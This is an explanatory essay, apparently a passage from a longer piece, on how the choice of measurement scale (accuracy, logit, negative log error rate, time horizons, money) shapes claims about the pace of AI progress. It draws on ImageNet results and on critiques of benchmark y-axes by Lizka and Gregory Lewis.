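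The standard errors come from the scatter of the results around each line, which mostly reflects uneven progress from year to year. Sampling noise is much smaller because the competition used at least 100,000 test photographs. Even the 2017 winner made more than 2,000 mistakes, so the sampling error in its y is only about 0.009.

The same calculation two years earlier would have led to a different conclusion. The next table splits the results up to 2015 into two halves.

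| Scale | Slope 2010–2012 | Slope 2013–2015 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (points a year) | 5.9 ± 2.0 | 4.1 ± 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Logit | 0.35 ± 0.13 | 0.64 ± 0.01 | 1.84 |
| Negative log score y | 0.118 ± 0.046 | 0.258 ± 0.009 | 2.19 |

Progress now appears to slow on accuracy and to speed up on the other two scales. With a threshold of 2, one of those that Ho and colleagues use, the analyst would report an acceleration on y but not on the logit. Each line is fitted to only three points, so the evidence is weaker than the small standard errors suggest. The change in the slope of y is 3.0 times its standard error, short of the 4.3 times that the usual 95% criterion requires with so little data.

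The apparent acceleration disappeared because y rose by 0.24 and 0.27 in 2014 and 2015 but only by 0.08 and 0.12 in 2016 and 2017. The labels may partly explain that slowdown. If 1% of the photographs had labels that no program could be expected to match, subtracting one percentage point from every error rate would raise the ratio for y over the full series from 1.12 to 1.47.

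## Whether equal steps on a transformed scale mean equal gains

Over the full ImageNet series, progress slowed to a quarter of its earlier pace on accuracy, but its pace barely changed on the logit and negative log scales. Testing the winning programs on more photographs could not settle which description is right, because all three scales are calculated from the same mistakes and rank the programs identically. If scores can only show which systems are better, any increasing transform fits them equally well. An analyst who says that progress sped up, or that capability doubled, needs a reason beyond the scores themselves for choosing that scale.

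### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Scales of measurement differ in how far we can change their numbers without losing information.

| Type of scale | Changes that lose nothing | Claims the scale supports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing transform | A is ahead of B | places in a race |
| Interval | x → mx + c, with m above 0 | the second gain was twice the first | degrees Celsius |
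| Ratio | x → mx, with m above 0 | A is twice B | kelvins, minutes |

Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 °C are 50, 68 and 104 °F. The second rise is twice the first on both scales, so comparing rises doesn't depend on which of the two we use. Ratios of the temperatures themselves do depend on it, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is only 1.36 times 50. To say how many times hotter one day is than another, we need a scale with a true zero, such as kelvin, on which 20 °C is 3.5% hotter than 10 °C.

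A claim that progress sped up compares two gains, so it needs at least an interval scale. "Capability doubled" needs a ratio scale.

An error count measures mistakes on a ratio scale, but it may measure capability only on an ordinal scale. Ten mistakes are twice as many as five, but a system that makes five isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that makes ten.

### The mix of items

In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026), Lizka, a researcher at Forethought, traces the difficulty to how people build benchmarks. A typical benchmark score is the share of tasks a model completes. The size of a gain is informative only if scores are proportional to the capability of interest. But designers choose which tasks to include and how to weight them, and a cluster of tasks at one level of difficulty stretches that part of the scale. The shape of a trend may therefore come from the choice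 of tasks. Lizka would use most benchmarks to rank models and record milestones, but not to look for speed-ups in progress or extend trend lines.

The essay's main example is FrontierMath, which then had 300 problems in its main set, so a gain of 20 percentage points meant 60 more solved problems. That gain could come from a broad advance in mathematics or from one new skill that solves 60 similar problems, and the score would be the same either way. It can also be unclear which of two models ranks higher. In December 2025, one Gemini 3 model solved about 40% of the main set and 20% of a harder tier, while another solved about 60% and 5%. Which was better at mathematics depends on how much weight the harder tier gets.

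The mix of easy and hard problems in a test can greatly affect the result. Suppose problems come in five levels of difficulty, and the best system solves everything up to level 1 in the first year, level 2 in the second, and so on. A hard test has 10, 10, 20, 30 and 30 problems at the five levels, and an easy test has 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
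| Accuracy, hard test | 10% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Accuracy, easy test | 30% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| y, hard test | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| y, easy test | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

In plain accuracy, the same systems improve by more each year on the hard test and by less each year on the easy one. On y, the yearly gain grows about sixfold on the hard test and is nearly steady on the easy one. The trends also differ on the logit scale, where the yearly gain rises from 0.81 to 1.25 on the hard test and falls from 1.25 to 0.81 on the easy one.

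We also cannot say that the systems improved at a steady rate, because their answers do not show how far apart the five levels are. The psychologist Joel Michell has raised this puzzle about test theory in general. If every system above an item's threshold succeeds and every system below it fails, the results give only an order. To estimate distances, we need systems that succeed on an item only some of the time, and an assumption about how their chance of success depends on ability.

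The mix of easy and hard items would not affect the change in y if every improvement cut the error rate on all items by the same factor. For example, if the rate falls from 2% to 1% on easy items and from 20% to 10% on hard ones, the average halves for any mixture of the two, and y rises by 0.30. The token argument implies this pattern near 100% accuracy. The pattern does not hold for an advance that makes 60 similar problems solvable but has no effect on the others.

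Questions that no system can solve shrink the gaps between systems on the negative log scale. Two systems that make 10 mistakes and 1 mistake on 100 questions are one nine apart, meaning a tenfold difference in error rate. If the designer adds 100 impossible questions, the gap falls to 0.04 nines. Adding 100 questions that both systems get right leaves the gap at one nine.

Lizka doubts that combining many benchmarks would average out such distortions. Designers want tests that separate current models, so new tests tend to cluster around the abilities those models have. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend may therefore provide about as much evidence as three independent ones.

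One reader of *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* asked for an example of a trend that was straightened by an artificial change of axis and then forecast badly. ImageNet gives this reader some support. A straight line fitted to the negative log of the error rate from 2010 to 2015 forecasts an error rate of 1.8% for 2017, not far from the actual 2.25%, whereas a line fitted to accuracy forecasts more than 100% correct. The negative-log forecast is worse, at 1.1%, if the line is fitted only to 2013–2015. As with the held-out tests, though, good forecasts don't mean that equal steps on an axis are equal gains.

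A second reader proposed treating each benchmark as a set of contests between pairs of models and computing Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings have a clear meaning, since a given difference always implies the same odds of winning. But they ignore the size of each win and measure success against other models rather than on the tasks themselves. The third suggested the share of people that a model outperforms. This is easy to understand, but it stops at 100%, so it saturates just as accuracy does.

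### From test scores to capability

Gregory Lewis takes the objection further in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (August 2026). The two essays are not fully independent, since Lewis wrote his as a contractor for Forethought and thanks Lizka for comments on drafts.

Using a test score to judge an outcome people care about takes two inferences, one from the score to the trait the test measures and another from that trait to the outcome. If the correlation at each step is positive, the higher scorer is usually the better choice. But the size of a score difference reflects the size of the difference in outcome only if both relationships are close to exact. For example, sprint times measure speed on a ratio scale, and speed helps footballers, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

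Lewis applies this to the Epoch Capabilities Index. If every benchmark had the same slope, a given rise in ability would add the same amount to the log odds of a right answer on all of them. The index would then be an interval scale, but only of success at answering benchmark questions. Without the assumption that all benchmarks follow curves of the same shape, the index would show only the order of the models. The actual index lies between these cases because its benchmark curves have different slopes but the same shape.

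Epoch AI describes the scale of its index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It also treats a change in the index's slope as a change in the pace of progress. It adds that other quantities need not be linear in the index. For example, when the index launched, each 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

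We can at least check whether people find equal jumps equally impressive, and an early result was unfavourable. Lewis points out that the first version of the scale made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people were less impressed by the later step. Ho and colleagues suggested that sparse data on the older models, or the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, might explain the mismatch. Lewis argues that the intervals come from the assumptions of the model behind the scale, so there was no reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

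The essay also suggests that part of the 2024 speed-up might reflect a change in the tests. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones, and many of them test the multi-step reasoning at which reasoning models excel. METR's task suite has a similar change, with its shortest tasks drawn from one collection and most of the others from another. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because a correct model would produce the same pattern if the new benchmarks were steeper. When a commenter proposed refitting the index with other curves, Lewis guessed that the speed-up would remain.

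Several respondents accept most of the argument, and one says that nearly everyone who works on these metrics agrees with it. Another objects to using temperature as the example of a well-behaved scale, because a chemist might reasonably count 300 kelvins as "twice" 290, presumably since many reactions roughly double in speed over ten degrees. This objection strengthens the case for choosing a scale by its purpose. Lewis's own account of temperature also supports that case, since mercury and alcohol thermometers disagree slightly between their fixed points, and physicists settled on a common scale only after long work on theory and instruments.

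One proposed remedy is to define the scales before testing any models. The *ADELE technical blog* describes how Zhou and colleagues specify a set of foundational capabilities instead of inferring hidden factors from scores. This makes it clearer what a scale measures, but its designers still have to justify the spacing of its levels.

### Working time, money and failure counts

Another remedy is to tie the scale to something outside the test, as METR does with the time people take to complete tasks. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) argued that these time horizons may add little information beyond accuracy, and a discussion followed about why they grow exponentially.

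One commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 75% of METR's tasks, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%. Yet when these scores were converted to time horizons in minutes, the horizon of Opus 4.5 was about twice that of GPT-5 and three times that of o3. The commenter credited METR with showing empirically that human completion times are spread roughly evenly on a log scale.

Someone who helped build the benchmark disagreed in a reply. They said the team had deliberately chosen tasks with a wide range of lengths, and the empirical work mostly showed that success rates follow a logistic curve in the time a task takes humans.

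Adding more long tasks to a suite would lower every model's accuracy but should leave each model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, about the same, apart from noise. This is an advantage of measuring capability in an external unit such as time, but it doesn't settle whether equal gains are equal numbers of minutes or equal numbers of doublings.

Lewis prefers doublings because Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, that update would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined. The METR team member gives another reason in reply. A complex task often consists of several simpler ones, so each level of complexity multiplies the time. A shopping trip, for example, consists of driving, shopping and driving back. Both reasons rest on intuitions about what capability is,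 but they at least offer a basis for making the axis logarithmic.

Equal steps in either minutes or doublings may not mean equal practical gains. In a note published by METR (2026), one of its time-horizon paper's main authors warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. A user may need to step in half as often, but the failures are more complicated and take longer to fix. In a reply, the team member guessed that a doubled horizon might speed up work on much longer tasks by a factor of only about 1.2.

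Money is another possible unit, but it can give different results from time. The same note cites OpenAI's finding on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, and leaves the result unexplained. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress because people care about money directly. Even when the unit is meaningful, though, extending a trend can be unsafe. One commenter liked revenue as a measure but observed that its trend would make Anthropic's revenue equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

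Failures per million uses is the measure closest to y, the negative log of the error rate. It is a ratio scale, and its meaning is clear to anyone affected by the failures. The value of another nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, therefore depends on who is affected.

### What a nine is worth to different users

Consider an agent that runs unattended a million times a year, where each failure costs $10. Its yearly failure bill is

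cost = uses × cost per failure × e

This user's bill falls in proportion to the error rate e, so every percentage point of accuracy saves the same $100,000. The ordinary percentage axis is therefore the best scale for this user. Each further nine of accuracy saves only a tenth as much as the one before.

If every failure costs the same amount, each tenfold cut in the error rate saves a tenth as much as the one before, however large that amount is. Suppose each failure of an autopilot costs $10 million. Over a million uses, raising its reliability from 99% to 99.9% would save $90 billion, and raising it from 99.9% to 99.99% would save another $9 billion. Costs proportional to failures therefore justify plotting the error rate itself, but plotting its logarithm needs a further reason.

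Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use coding agents. The first checks the code at regular intervals and wants it to be right more often, while the second wants the agent to complete longer tasks at an acceptable success rate. By the step argument, each additional nine of accuracy multiplies the length of task that the agent completes half the time by about ten. If the first engineer spends 2 minutes checking each answer and 10 minutes repairing each wrong one, the average time per answer is 2 + 10e minutes, where e is the error rate.

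| What the user values | 90% to 99% | 99% to 99.9% | 99.9% to 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended agent: failure costs saved per year | $900,000 | $90,000 | $9,000 |
| First engineer: minutes saved per answer | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Second engineer: steps added to feasible length | 62 | 624 | 6,238 |
| Second engineer: rise in log10 of feasible length | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nines are equally valuable only in the last row, which assumes that the second engineer's benefit grows with the logarithm of task length, so that going from 10 steps to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. If each extra step is worth the same amount, every nine is worth ten times the previous one, and y understates the later gains. Fogelson and colleagues show that the feasible length has no upper limit, but not that its value grows logarithmically.

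For the first engineer, going from 99% to 99.9% saves about five seconds per answer, because most of the remaining time goes on checking. The saving is larger if the engineer can stop checking. Suppose checks catch every mistake, and each uncaught mistake loses the engineer 1,000 minutes. Without checks, the average loss is 1,000e minutes per answer, where e is the error rate. This is less than the 2 + 10e minutes spent with checks once accuracy exceeds about 99.8%. At 99.9%, the engineer can therefore skip the checks and spend an average of 1 minute per answer, compared with 2.1 at 99%. Going from 99% to 99.9% then saves 1.1 minutes, more than the 0.9 minutes saved by going from 90% to 99%.

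METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because reliability is critical or mistakes are hard to spot. Time horizons can't yet serve users with such needs, METR explains, because measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks capped success at 98%, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

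The logarithm is also useful when the harm from a failure changes over time. Fogelson and colleagues consider misaligned behaviour that becomes more harmful as models become more capable. If the harm per incident grows by a factor r each year, expected harm after t years is proportional to e × r^t. Its base-10 logarithm is t log10(r) − y, plus a constant, so expected harm falls only if y rises by more than log10(r) a year. If the harm per incident doubles every year, y must rise by more than 0.30 nines a year. The log scale lets us compare the growth in harm per incident directly with the fall in the error rate, without assuming that every nine has the same value.

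Some users don't need to know the distances between scores. If a contract goes to whichever model performs best, only the ranking matters. If a capability becomes dangerous at a known level of performance, the date when models reach that level matters, and that date is the same whichever scale is used. The choice of threshold still has to be justified, and Lewis warns that analysts who extend a trend to a chosen threshold can postpone justifying it.

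### Justifying a scale

An analyst who publishes a trend in the negative log of the error rate should name the quantity of interest, explain why equal steps on this scale mean equal gains in that quantity, and show the result on at least one alternative scale. If the explanation relies on task length, it should include evidence that benchmark errors resemble errors in long tasks and that value grows with the log of task length.

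The ImageNet results show how the justification can change the conclusion. Suppose a photo archive pays people to correct wrong labels, and its photographs resemble those in the competition. Its correction costs are proportional to the number of wrong labels per 1,000 photographs. That number fell by about 59 a year from 2010 to 2013 and by 14 a year from 2014 to 2017. The archive can correctly report that its yearly savings shrank to about a quarter of their earlier size and that the negative log of the error rate showed no clear change of pace.

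The slope of y measures how quickly programs were eliminating their remaining mistakes. It implies that the error rate halved about every 2.2 years in the first period and every 2.0 years in the second. A researcher can report a roughly steady proportional decline and note that the logit gives a slight slowdown instead of a slight speed-up. To claim that the programs' ability to recognise images also grew steadily, the researcher would need a further argument that each halving of the error rate requires the same increase in ability.
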